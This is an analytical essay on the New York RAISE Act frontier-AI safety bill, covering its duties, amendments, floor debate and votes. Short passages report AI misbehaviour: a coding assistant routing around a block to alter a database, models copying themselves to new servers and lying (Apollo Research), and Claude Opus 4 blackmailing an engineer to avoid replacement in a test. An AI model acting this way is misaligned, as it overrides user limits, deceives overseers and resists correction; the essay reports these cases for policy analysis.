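Most of the duties depended on critical harm, which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer had caused or materially enabled by creating, using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm also had to result either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with limited human intervention in a way that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross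 negligence. Labenz called the second category "automated crime", and Bores said he would adopt the phrase.

If another person did the damage, the developer was responsible only if its activities had made the damage substantially easier or more likely. In Bores's example, a developer would not be responsible for a chatbot that gives the same overview of building a nuclear weapon as a Google search. The bill also did not cover ordinary accidents, however many people they killed.

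Bores also said that the bill did not require companies to consider the risk of cyberattacks, because AI already posed that risk and "maybe that ship has sailed". That is only partly right. The bill's definition would exclude an attack by a human hacker who used a model as a tool. But it would seem to cover a model that broke into computers largely on its own and caused a billion dollars in losses, because breaking into computers to do damage is a crime. His own memo had listed "massive cyber attacks" among the dangers of AI.

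### The four duties

Bores usually summarized the bill as four requirements: a safety plan, an outside audit, disclosure of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

The bill required a large developer to put a written safety plan into effect before deploying a frontier model. The plan had to describe protections against critical harm, and cybersecurity good enough to keep "sophisticated actors" from stealing or misusing the model. It had to explain in detail how the company would test for unreasonable risk, including the risk that somebody might modify the model or use it to build another. It had to name the senior staff responsible for compliance.

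The company had to publish the plan, with redactions to protect trade secrets, confidential information and public safety, and show the attorney general the full version on request. It had to review the plan every year and keep records of its safety tests until five years after it stopped deploying the model. The records had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Bores explained that the phrase about sophisticated actors meant foreign governments. All cybersecurity starts from a threat model, an assumption about who might attack and with what resources, and he thought a company that applied normal corporate security to these AI models was probably doing too little. He was drawing on his experience at Palantir, where he had built software to help the government defend itself after a foreign hack. The drafting was rougher in the section on testing, which used two terms the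 bill did not define, "critical risk" and "foundation model". An amended text from the New York State Senate replaced both with defined terms.

The bill also required large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. The auditor would see the unredacted documents and write a report assessing the developer's internal controls and listing any violations. The developer would then have to publish the report, again with redactions.

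MIT Technology Review noted that SB 1047 had already required outside audits, so Bores's contribution was a model for how they might work. He compared them to SOC 2, in which outside auditors review how well a company protects its data. These auditors take account of a company's size and risks instead of working through a fixed checklist, he said, and every AI company that the bill would cover already demanded a SOC 2 review from its own suppliers. If so, those companies could hardly call outside review unworkable. It is a practical argument that someone who had sold software to large institutions would be likely to make.

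Labenz pointed out a weakness in the comparison. The organizations that test frontier models for danger depend on the AI companies for access, and he had seen them speak carefully in public to avoid losing it. Under the bill, the company would also choose and pay its auditor. Bores acknowledged the problem. He said the government would not license the auditors, and the industry might always capture them in such an open market. He preferred to watch how the market developed before legislating further. The bill required only that auditors be independent and follow "best practices", a demanding standard for a field with few settled practices. Testers often warn that they may not have elicited everything a model can do.

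Bores also overstated how far companies had already agreed to audits. He told Labenz that third-party audits were part of the voluntary commitments they made under Biden. Those commitments included red-teaming by outsiders, which is different from auditing whether a company has followed the law and its own safety plan.

The third duty was to tell the attorney general about any safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. The bill listed four kinds of incident: a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of its safety controls, and unauthorized use. Labenz mentioned a friend whose AI coding assistant, when blocked from doing something one way, had found another and altered a database he never meant to change. Bores replied that an incident counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical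 harm. He said a company would have to report the theft of its code by China, but not a janitor seeing some code because an employee had stayed logged in overnight.

The bill also barred large developers and their contractors from punishing employees for telling the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. Employees needed only reasonable cause to believe the risk existed, and they were protected even if the company was breaking no law. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. A company that retaliated would have to pay the employee up to $10,000, and a court could order it to stop. Bores admitted that the sum was "nothing compared to the resources here", but said it was the standard figure in New York labor law and that legislators had resisted raising it even for violations involving child workers.

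When Labenz suggested a compromise that would require little more than the plan, Bores said the bill was already a compromise and that all four parts were essential. The version that passed a few weeks later had neither the audit nor the whistleblower section.

### The ban on unreasonable risk

The bill also barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Bores's list of four tended to obscure this outright prohibition.

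Bores explained the prohibition by comparing AI companies to tobacco companies, which knew that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them. He argued that a company should not release a model if its own tests showed that the model could cause critical harm. He described the bill as a whole as largely letting companies grade their own homework. The prohibition was stricter than these descriptions suggest because its text did not mention a company's own tests. A developer whose tests had found nothing could still have broken the law if the risk was in fact unreasonable.

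The bill did not define "unreasonable". Bores said that courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done, and that a law specifying the correct tests would be out of date within months. About as many people had asked him for more detail as for less, which he took as a sign that the balance was about right.

Labenz showed how hard the standard might be to apply. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the expected death toll is 100, which is the threshold for critical harm. But nobody can estimate such a small probability with any confidence, and the bill didn't specify how small it had to be, so a company, an auditor and a judge could reach different conclusions from the same test results.

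The question was most pressing for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot stop people from removing the safeguards. Bores did not exempt these models. He thought it inconsistent for companies to ask for rules based on risk and then want regulators to ignore the decision that most affects that risk. He also doubted that the rule would change much, because he thought that no current model reached the threshold and that no company's board would want to release one that did. Labenz broadly supported the bill but expected that within a model generation or two it might lead a company such as Meta to hold a model back.

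The bill defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as releasing it to the public, so a company that kept a model for its own staff would generally need a safety plan too. It made exceptions for training, developing and evaluating models and for complying with the law. When Labenz assumed that the bill ignored internal use, Bores corrected him, saying that more of the risk now came from such use.

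The exception for development was narrower than it looks. It covered use reasonably necessary for developing "the frontier model", apparently meaning the model being used. A company would therefore probably have been deploying its latest model if it used that model to write code for the next one. Covering this in early 2025 was farsighted, although the wording left a company's lawyers plenty of room to disagree.

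### Exemptions and penalties

The bill exempted universities for academic research. It also exempted work under a federal contract where the bill's requirements strictly conflicted with the contract's terms. If a company sold all its rights in a model, the buyer took on the duties.

A company about to become a large developer had to write and publish a safety plan, without the sections on testing, before training the model that would take it over the threshold. Established large developers had no matching duty before training, only before deployment. This was a little odd, since they were the companies most likely to train the most dangerous models.

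The attorney general could sue to enforce the bill. For violations other than retaliation, the maximum penalty was 5% of the total compute cost of the developer's frontier models for the first violation and 15% after that. A developer that had spent $1 billion would have faced up to $50 million and then $150 million. Developers had to report their compute costs to the attorney general every year, so they supplied the figure that determined their own maximum fine, though knowingly giving a false one was itself a violation.

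When Labenz said in May that the maximum fine was $30 million, Bores agreed. They were describing the amended text, which had fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. Those are 5% and 15% of $200 million, so the change raised the maximum for companies that had spent less than $200 million on their frontier models and lowered it for those that had spent more. Labenz thought a company might simply pay $30 million to make a problem go away.

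The introduced bill made it harder for companies to avoid paying. A company could not use a contract to shift its liability onto its customers. If it had set up subsidiaries to limit its liability unreasonably, and this would hinder the recovery of penalties, a court could hold the whole group responsible.

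## March to June 2025: how he presented the bill and won support in Albany

Bores introduced the RAISE Act on March 5, 2025, fourteen weeks before the legislature planned to adjourn on June 12. He needed majorities in two houses with few technically trained members, and he wanted to avoid turning the whole AI industry against the bill. He made different arguments to companies, legislators and worried voters, and some were much stronger than others.

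### A floor under the competition

Bores told the industry that the bill would require little of it. In March he told City & State that most of the leading companies already mostly met the minimum standards it set, apart from "a few specific details". An obvious objection is that a law has little point if companies already obey it.

Bores answered that competition would weaken good practice. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an op-ed from that November, he imagined two companies. Company A tests a model for six months, while Company B tests for three and launches first. Company A loses market share, so it tests its next model for three months, then two, then one. The companies might both prefer a market in which everyone tests for six months, but one that did so alone would lose market share. A rule that binds both removes the advantage of testing less. On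 this view, the law is worth having even though most companies meet its standard today, because its purpose is to stop them from dropping below it later.

The bill did only part of this. It set no minimum testing time and named no tests, so Company A could publish a plan that called for one month of testing and probably comply. The firmest limit was the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Otherwise the bill relied heavily on publicity. A company that weakened its plan would have to publish the new version, and a journalist or the attorney general might notice the change.

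Bores cited New York's cybersecurity rules as a precedent. The state imposed security rules on financial institutions in 2017 and extended data-security duties to any business holding New Yorkers' information in 2019. Companies had to run a security program and report breaches, and the financial industry did not leave New York. This is a good answer to the claim that such rules drive companies away, but it is weaker evidence that the RAISE Act would work. Data breaches are common, so the attorney general has had many to investigate and has won settlements over them. The catastrophes covered by Bores's bill might never happen, and a lawsuit after one would come too late to prevent the harm.

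In August, Gounardes and Bores cited a second precedent in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (Gounardes, 2025). They pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice, and argued that these companies could therefore comply with the RAISE Act too. The agreement supports the claim that the bill's duties were feasible. It also suggests that the New York law would require the least change from companies that had signed the code and the most from those, like Meta, that had refused.

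Bores's remark on The Cognitive Revolution about companies grading their own homework would reassure a company that feared state inspectors, but it would worry anyone who distrusted the companies. In the spring he could tell the doubters that the bill required an outside audit, but that requirement was gone by the time the bill passed.

### Old promises and new penalties

Bores and Gounardes made a related argument to legislators in *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, a May 2025 op-ed for City & State's political readership. They listed the bill's four duties and wrote that it "codifies what some responsible AI companies have already promised to do".

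That was true of the safety plan and, roughly, of the ban on unreasonable risk, since both resembled promises companies had made in Seoul. But the companies had not promised to report incidents to a state within 72 hours, pay for yearly compliance audits or give whistleblowers new legal protection. The argument became more accurate in June, when the sponsors cut the audit requirement and the whistleblower section. On the night the bill passed, Bores posted that developers had promised to keep people safe and that the bill "ensures they keep that promise", according to O'Donnell Solutions' *Monday Morning Memo* (2025).

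He used the same argument against industry lobbying. In May a coalition of industry groups and technology advocates wrote that the bill would "impose unworkable burdens on technology developers". Bores replied that the major companies had volunteered for many of the requirements under Biden, according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*. A company can hardly call a requirement to write a document unworkable if it has already written one. But it could make a voluntary promise sincerely and still oppose the law, because it can revise the promise at any time and would pay no fine for breaking it, whereas a repeated violation of the amended bill could have cost $30 million.

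The op-ed was also imprecise about who would have to comply. Bores and Gounardes wrote that the bill applied only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on the most advanced systems. The bill's threshold was total spending of just over $100 million, which a company could have reached over several years.

### Uranium, tobacco and seat belts

Bores relied on comparisons when speaking to people outside the industry. When City & State asked whether lawmakers should approach AI with optimism, he compared it to a ball of uranium, which could go into a bomb or help power thousands of homes. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect, but it does convey that the same ability can help or harm. Newsio's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act* (2025) reported that he made this point again on CNBC in November, saying that the pathways that might let AI cure diseases might also let it build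 a biological weapon. But a nuclear plant in the United States needs a federal license, and inspectors check it against detailed engineering standards. Taken seriously, the uranium comparison would justify a much stricter law than Bores's bill, which included no licensing, state inspectors or technical standards.

On CNBC he again used his tobacco comparison to defend the ban on unreasonable risk, adding that the cigarette companies had publicly denied what they knew. He said opponents had fought this part of the bill fiercely. Legislators could follow the comparison without a technical background, but it fits AI companies only loosely. Cigarettes were already killing people in measurable numbers, whereas the disasters in the bill were forecasts. The AI companies also weren't simply hiding the danger, since the sponsors' own op-ed quoted OpenAI's finding that its latest model was "on the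 cusp" of being able to help novices reproduce a known biological threat. The tobacco example works better as a warning about how companies might behave if being honest about risks hurt their business.

The op-ed also cited two test results. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, evaluators rated one model's plans for biological weapons above those of PhD-level experts 72% of the time. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had found that models told to pursue a goal at all costs would try to copy themselves to new servers and lie about it. Both results were good reasons for concern, but making a working weapon takes much more than a good written plan, and Apollo had given the models an unusually forceful instruction.

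Gounardes, who had sponsored a 2024 state law restricting addictive social media feeds for children, spoke more directly to parents. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025), he asked whether they would let a child ride in a car with no seat belt or airbags. Unlike a seat belt, which protects the individual passenger, the RAISE Act dealt only with large disasters and offered nothing to an individual child harmed by a chatbot.

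Bores took care not to sound like an opponent of AI. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that government and schools should make far more use of existing tools, and that he worried about future research without guardrails. He accepted the label "short term bullish, long term kind of wary". This position suited the podcast's technical audience and set him apart in Albany, where his colleagues' AI bills mostly dealt with present harms. The bill only partly reflected his worry about research, since most of its duties began when a company deployed a model, though it defined deployment broadly enough to include much internal use.

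He doubted that AI would rank near the top of a poll in his district, where people worried about the cost of living, public safety and schools. But he said people were usually relieved when he mentioned his background. They told him they were terrified, did not know what to do and were glad somebody was thinking about it. This is only his account, but it suggests that his degree helped him politically even with people who would never read the bill.

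### The sponsors and the 55 organizations

The sponsor lists are the best evidence of support inside the legislature. At the end of March, the New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* listed 17 co-sponsors. The first was Micah Lasher, an Upper West Side Democrat who would beat Bores in the congressional primary the next year. By about the end of May there were at least 35, including two Republicans, Keith Brown of Long Island and Michael Tannousis of Staten Island, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). The final count was 48 sponsors, nearly a third of the Assembly, according to Open States' *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). The lists show that the bill had some support in both parties well before the vote, though adding a name takes little effort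 and does not mean that a legislator had studied frontier models.

Bores also had a useful relationship with Edward Ra, a Republican who co-chaired a caucus of younger legislators with him. Before seeing a draft, Ra said in Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* that he had no general problem with requiring safety plans, because "sometimes you do have to put some of that into writing".

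In the Senate, Gounardes introduced the matching bill and took it through the same two rounds of amendment. The final print lists 12 co-sponsors, including Republicans George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo. BillTrack50 (2025) lists several more Democrats as co-sponsors, including Kristen Gonzalez, who chaired the Internet and Technology Committee. In May, Gonzalez held a news conference to promote the bill and a package of other AI bills. The bill stayed in her committee until the last day of the session.

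Support outside the legislature is harder to measure. In September 2026 Bores said the coalition had 55 organizations, with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools (Gioino, 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*). Pluribus News reported in May 2025 that labor unions, youth online safety groups and privacy advocates were backing the legislature's AI push. But that push also covered film jobs, discrimination and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, so some of those groups may have cared little about frontier models. A clear union endorsement of the RAISE Act itself came in November 2025, after the bill had passed. Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation, which represents state workers, made the case for it with Bores in *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025).

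Bores also told Tech Brew that some venture capital firms, New York start-ups, many academics and two of the "godfathers of AI" supported the details of the bill. The nickname usually refers to the researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Bores presumably meant Hinton and Bengio, since LeCun had opposed SB 1047.

There was also a public campaign for the bill. The Cognitive Revolution's page for Bores's interview linked to an online form for supporting the bill, on a platform that advocacy groups use to send messages to officials. The link doesn't show how many people wrote in. Bores also presented the bill as part of a wider movement, naming similar efforts in Illinois, Massachusetts, Vermont and Colorado.

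He was less fair to his opponents. He told Gioino that they were always the same "small subset of Silicon Valley" that wanted no regulation of AI at all. That may have been true of some of them, but Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, also opposed the bill, and its president, Julie Samuels, said the group did not object to state regulation. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as decisions about health care, according to WRVO's *NY lawmakers want to avoid 'critical harm' by AI* (2025). Her approach is still a form of regulation, though it may be inadequate, since a model that helps someone make a weapon is not confined to one approved use.

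### The proposal in Congress to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from regulating AI models for ten years. In a joint response on May 12, *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* (Gounardes, 2025), Gounardes and Bores argued that nobody could declare AI safe and then leave it unmonitored for a decade, because the technology kept changing. The House passed the ban that month as part of President Trump's tax bill. By mid-June a Senate committee had softened it so that states could keep regulating AI if they gave up federal broadband money.

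The ban could have made the RAISE Act worthless, but the threat of it also helped the bill's sponsors. Gonzalez wrote in City & State that she had organized a letter against the ban, signed by more than 50 New York legislators. She and her colleagues then used the threat as a reason to pass their AI bills before adjourning. Bores told Pluribus News that his bill could not wait another year, because AI was changing quickly and the Trump administration had made clear that it favored innovation over regulation. In June, Governor Hochul wrote to US Senate leaders to defend the states' right to protect their citizens, though this did not commit her to Bores's bill.

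Supporters of a federal ban argued that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. Bores partly agreed, telling Tech Brew that fifty different rules forever would be bad and that a federal law would be the best solution for many aspects of AI. But he argued that states could experiment and correct their mistakes sooner. By his figures, Congress passed 27 laws in 2023 and New York passed 774, and New York regularly let laws expire or changed them. He said he would consider it a failure if the RAISE Act were the only standard five or ten years later.

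The totals overstate Albany's output relative to that of Congress, because many of Albany's bills are local matters such as sales tax extensions, while Congress packs a great deal into a few large bills. But his point about speed does not depend on the totals, since New York was about to pass a frontier AI law within months of its introduction and Congress had not passed one. Congress eventually dropped the ban from the tax bill.

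### What the amendments took out

Bores told Tech Brew that industry suggested more edits after he published the bill, and that he amended it in May and again in June. Version A appeared in the Assembly on May 16. According to Open States, the Senate printed its own version A on June 3, and version B appeared in both houses on June 9. Because a bill must wait three days before a vote, version B was effectively the last chance to change the text.

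The table compares the bill as introduced in the Assembly, version A as printed by the Senate, and version B, which both houses passed.

| Provision | Introduced bill | Version A | Version B (bill as passed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
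| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Homeland security division | Both |
| Human involvement in "automated crime" | Limited | Limited | None that is meaningful |
| Safety plan before training, for a company about to become a large developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rules against shifting liability to customers or subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No |

Version A made the bill tougher in places. A company's tests now had to consider whether a model could escape the control of its developer or user, and whether it would become more dangerous when run with more computing power. The computing power requirement was technically astute, because developers were getting much better results by letting finished models compute for longer. But version A also loosened the exception for development, so that a company could use a model to develop that model without showing that the use was "reasonably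 necessary".

Version B made much deeper cuts, removing two of the four duties that Bores had called essential. In a June 24 radio interview, Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), he discussed how the amendments had curtailed the bill.

According to MultiState, Bores explained the whistleblower cut by saying that existing labor law already covered most and perhaps all of the same conduct. This is largely right, since New York's general whistleblower law protects employees and many contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. But it does not cover the unpaid advisers whom Bores had included. An employee worried about an unlikely catastrophe might also struggle to show that the danger was "specific", which the introduced bill had not required.

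Losing the audit mattered more, because no existing law served the same purpose. According to MultiState, critics objected to the audit because they had doubts about its cost and effectiveness. Less than a week after the vote, an expert group that California Governor Newsom had set up recommended third-party audits in its final report.

Version B also dropped the earlier versions' requirement that a safety plan be detailed enough for an outsider to tell easily whether the company had followed it. This made the missing audit more serious, because it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague plan. Version B counted only the final training run toward a model's compute cost, leaving out experiments and failed attempts, so a company could spend more before the bill applied to it.

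The changes to the definition of critical harm were just as important. Under the introduced bill, harm from a pathogen that a terrorist made with a model's help counted against the developer if the developer's activities had made the attack substantially easier or more likely. Version B required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the attacker's conduct be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and that better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The second condition would be hard to meet, since a mass killing is hardly ever the probable result of releasing one model, even recklessly. The changes also narrowed the ban on unreasonable risk, which depended on the definition of critical harm.

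The compute threshold and the distillation clause, the parts closest to Bores's technical training, remained with small changes. The safety plan, the 72-hour deadline and the wording of the ban also remained largely the same. He gave up most on who would check the companies' work and how easily they could avoid responsibility, issues on which his knowledge of machine learning gave him little bargaining power.

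Many people missed the cuts. Gounardes's statement on the day of the vote correctly listed safety plans, incident reports and civil penalties. But the Assembly's press release of June 13 still mentioned third-party review, as did WRVO three days later. *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* (Crouse, 2025) also included audits, and O'Donnell Solutions wrote that the bill protected whistleblowers. Version B did still mention third parties. A company had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and its safety plan had to enable "the large developer or third party" to comply with the law, but no outsider had to review the tests or the plan.

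## June 12, 2025: the Assembly floor debate

June 12 was the last scheduled day of the session and the first day either house could vote on version B. According to Open States, the Assembly reported the bill from committee, referred it to the Rules Committee, placed it on the calendar and swapped it for the Senate's identical text, all that day. Bores then answered questions on the floor for about 90 minutes.

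In the New York Assembly, members who doubt a bill can question its sponsor, who has to answer on the spot. At least six Republicans questioned Bores on the floor, and some of them had misunderstood what the bill did. He had more time to choose his words in his op-eds, and his longest interview was with a podcast host who broadly supported the bill, which makes the debate the best public record of his expertise at work. But few of the questions were technical, so the debate tested how well he could explain the bill to non-specialists more than how much he knew about AI.

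### Blumencranz and the number 100

Jake Blumencranz, a Long Island Republican, asked about the definition of critical harm, which set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. He imagined a frontier model that committed "a horrible crime like take down a plane". A crash with 87 passengers would fall below the threshold and one with 110 would not, and he asked what that difference would mean for the developer.

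Bores replied that the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case, already dealt with liability after a disaster. He said the bill was instead meant to tell developers which extreme outcomes they had to plan and test for, and it had to set the threshold somewhere. Blumencranz concluded that the number was "not arbitrary, but it's a little arbitrary". Bores more or less agreed, saying "any time you choose any number, right, you're making a choice".

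Bores settled this exchange with legal knowledge, by distinguishing a duty to prepare for harm from liability for harm already done. He could have added that the duty to prepare depended on what a model might do. A model able to crash a plane with 87 people aboard could probably crash a larger one, so a developer would have had to guard against both.

However, his appeal to the common law was weaker than it sounded. Three days earlier he had introduced his separate liability bill, which he would have had little reason to write if the common law reliably compensated victims when a model caused a disaster by itself.

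### Maher and the spreadsheet

Brian Maher, a Hudson Valley Republican, asked whether the bill might apply to ordinary software. He described using Excel to sort 500 companies alphabetically. He suggested that the sort might disadvantage names from the end of the alphabet and so discriminate against an Asian population, and he asked whether there would be "punitive liability."

Bores said no, for four reasons:

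- The bill created no new private right of action, meaning no new way for individuals to sue.
- Sorting a list in Excel did not meet the general definition of artificial intelligence.
- Excel was not a frontier model, because nobody had used 10^26 operations and $100 million to train it.
- The bill had no clauses on bias or discrimination, which he called real problems for other legislation.

Either the training threshold or the absence of a discrimination clause would have been enough to answer the question. The point about private lawsuits was the weakest of the four because the attorney general could still have sued. Elementary technical knowledge helped, but a colleague who had read the definitions carefully could have given much the same answer. Bores correctly gave the threshold in floating-point operations (FLOPs), having mistakenly given it in parameters on the podcast.

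Maher's worry was more reasonable than his example, because software that ranks people or firms can discriminate without anyone intending it. But the worry applied to Bores's separate consumer protection bill on AI in consequential decisions, not to the RAISE Act.

### Norber and Walsh on who should regulate

Daniel Norber, another Long Island Republican, said people had long argued over whether AI would lead to "a Terminator 2 scenario" or be the best thing that ever happened to humanity. He worried that the bill would frighten people because New York would in effect be admitting that it needed protection from biological warfare. He asked whether other states were agreeing to similar rules and whether existing federal agencies could handle the issue instead. Bores called the last a "great question for whichever party is currently controlling these agencies".

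Bores answered that point with a jab at the Republicans, who controlled the federal government, rather than with technical or legal knowledge. He had a better legal answer, which was that no federal law required AI companies to write safety plans, and that the federal duty to report very large training runs had ended when Biden's executive order was revoked. Norber's concern about frightening the public was a question of political judgment, and Bores's comparisons with uranium and tobacco had not been reassuring.

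Mary Beth Walsh, a Republican from the Albany area, asked whether a federal law would be preferable and whether the bill would help or hinder AI development in New York. Bores agreed that a federal law would be welcome. He said the bill would help the industry by protecting developers from the consequences of their own competition. This repeated his race-to-the-bottom argument, which rests more on economics than on computer science. His years in the industry make him credible on how companies respond to competition, but he had no evidence about the bill's effect on New York in particular.

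The bill's scope addressed the worry about competitiveness more directly. It covered any frontier model that a company developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York. A company that moved its engineers to New Jersey would still have had to comply to offer the model to New Yorkers, so the bill gave it little reason to move.

Bores also pointed several times to AI developers' own calls for regulation as evidence that the state needed the bill. Those calls make it harder for those companies to reject regulation in principle, but commit them to very little in practice. A company could call for regulation and still prefer, as Walsh did, a single federal law.

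### Chang and Novakhov on how AI might kill people

Lester Chang, a Brooklyn Republican, mentioned his training in AI and cybersecurity. He said he could see AI changing markets, the fashion industry and animation, "but I don't see deaths". The only danger he saw was "scamming and stealing our secrets and money". Bores answered that the bill was more concerned with bioterrorism, and that he was excited about what AI could do for cybersecurity defense.

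Chang's question needed a technical answer more than any other that evening, but a computer science degree was of limited use in answering it. Showing how a language model could contribute to mass deaths requires identifying the steps in making a pathogen at which an untrained person would fail, then showing that a model can get that person past them. Biologists and people who test models do that work, and Bores could only report their findings.

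A researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, had published a more serious version of Chang's doubt the day before. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) argued that the real risk came from how easily people could get the precursor materials for such weapons, not from AI systems. This is a fair point about priorities but a weak argument against the bill. An attacker needs both materials and know-how, so a government can reduce the risk by making either or both harder to obtain.

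Chang's own remark that critical infrastructure "is based on information" suggested one way people could die. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals or a power grid could kill people, and the bill could have covered such an attack if a model carried it out by itself. Bores's hopes for cyber defense were reasonable, but he didn't address this risk.

Michael Novakhov, also a Brooklyn Republican, asked what problems the bill was meant to prevent. Bores again named bioterrorism. He added that models would sometimes refuse to be shut down, to the point of blackmailing their developers.

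He was presumably referring to tests that Anthropic had published in May. The company gave its model Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional firm, with access to emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had deliberately designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the result was a good reason to test models before release but weak evidence of how often they would do this in ordinary use. Following the research closely helped Bores here by giving him a recent, concrete example that few of his colleagues would have known. The bill also dealt with the problem by requiring developers to test whether a model could evade their control, although blackmailing one engineer would have fallen far short of critical harm.

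Gounardes made a much bolder claim in the Senate. Explaining his vote, he mentioned the creation of chemical and biological weapons and said the technology "right now is fully capable of" such things, according to the official transcript, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025). His own press release that day was more cautious, repeating the "on the cusp" finding from OpenAI that the sponsors had quoted in May. Bores had said in the spring that he thought no current model was dangerous enough to fall under the bill's ban. If Gounardes was right, the bill might have barred companies from deploying models that millions of people were already using, which is not how either sponsor had presented it.

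### The one-employee estimate

When members worried about the burden on companies, Bores repeatedly cited opponents' figures. He said that "what came in as an opposition memo" had estimated that compliance would take one full-time employee. He almost certainly meant Rinehart's article, which gives that figure. His phrase "they estimated" could easily suggest that AI companies had conceded the point, but Rinehart, who opposed the bill, does not speak for a company that would have had to comply with it.

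Rinehart got the figure in an unusual way. He asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier AI company would need to comply with it in the first year and in each later year. The first-year estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or 0.51 to 1.35 full-time employees working 52 forty-hour weeks. The estimates for later years ranged from 280 to 1,600 hours, or 0.13 to 0.77 employees. Bores therefore reported the first-year estimate fairly, though he could have added that the estimates for later years were lower.

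The estimate is still weak evidence. In earlier work, Rinehart had compared language models' answers with official cost estimates for three AI bills. The models' figures were often similar to the official ones, though with higher continuing costs. But Rinehart warned that official projections "may be overly optimistic" and that the real cost of compliance might be much higher. If the official estimates are too low, the models' rough agreement with them doesn't show that the models are accurate. For this law, the highest answer for later years was also almost six times the lowest. Rinehart took this spread as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be in practice, but it could equally mean that the answers were guesses.

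He also appears to have estimated the costs of an earlier version of the bill. His article describes outside audits, whistleblower protection and fines tied to compute costs, all of which the sponsors had already removed. If the models were given the introduced bill, their estimates should be somewhat too high for the bill as passed.

A bigger problem is which hours to count. One employee is a believable figure only for the extra work at a company that already tests its frontier models for their ability to help with biological weapons, secures their weights against foreign governments and investigates every incident, and now has to document that work, publish its safety plan and report incidents to the state. A company starting from nothing would need far more people. Staff hours also leave out lawyers' fees, computing power for tests and, potentially the largest cost, the revenue a company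 would lose if the ban on unreasonable risk made it delay a model.

Even so, Bores's broader point would hold if the first-year estimate were ten times too low. A company would then need between 5 and 14 employees, a small expense next to more than $100 million in training costs. The estimate suggests that paperwork would not cripple a large developer, but it is too rough for legislators to predict how many people a company would have to hire, and Bores relied on it too heavily.

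Besides objecting to the cost, Rinehart argued that the bill's requirements duplicated one another. He asked why a developer whose model had passed an independent audit should still have to meet a separate standard of reasonableness before deploying it. Before the floor debate, the sponsors removed that duplication by dropping the audit requirement.

### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill 119 to 22. Democrats held 103 of the 150 seats, so at least 16 Republicans must have voted for it. Steven Otis, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly's science and technology committee, had spoken in support during the debate.

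The Senate had already passed the bill 58–1, with the only vote against it from a Democrat, Jeremy Cooney of Rochester. Senators can ask to lay a bill aside for later debate, and Republicans did this with several bills that day. Nobody did it with the RAISE Act, so it passed without debate, and Gounardes spoke only to explain his vote. Republicans were willing to oppose other bills. The New York State Senate transcript shows that 21 Republican senators voted as a bloc against a tax bill 22 places further down the calendar. Bores was justified in calling the RAISE Act a "bipartisan bill" in the post that O'Donnell Solutions reprinted.

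These tallies suggest the debate changed few votes. The bill needed 76 votes in the Assembly and had 48 sponsors before the debate, and Assembly leaders rarely bring a bill to the floor without knowing it will pass. The bill also met more opposition in the Assembly, where about 16% of voting members opposed it after 90 minutes of answers from its author, than in the Senate, where fewer than 2% did without hearing any debate. Bores may have reassured a few undecided Republicans, but no public record shows that he did.

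The debate probably mattered more to people outside the chamber. It publicly recorded what Bores thought his bill covered, which a lawyer could cite if a company and the attorney general later disagreed about an unclear phrase. It also helped his reputation, and a fundraiser later recommended the recording as evidence that he understood AI safety.

Both margins were larger than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, which is 100 votes in the Assembly and 42 in the Senate. In theory, this put the sponsors in a strong position with Governor Hochul, but New York's legislature hardly ever overrides a governor, and Democrats who voted for the bill in June had not committed to overriding a Democratic governor's veto in December.

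## June to December 2025: technical objections and his replies

After June 12, only Governor Hochul could stop the RAISE Act. The Senate did not send her the bill until December 9, according to Open States, so opponents had almost six months to persuade her. Several of their objections implied that Bores and Gounardes had misunderstood the technology. Some were factual claims about how models work or what the bill required, which an engineer or a careful reader could check. Others raised questions that computer science could not settle, about how much risk New York should accept or how a judge might read a vague phrase.

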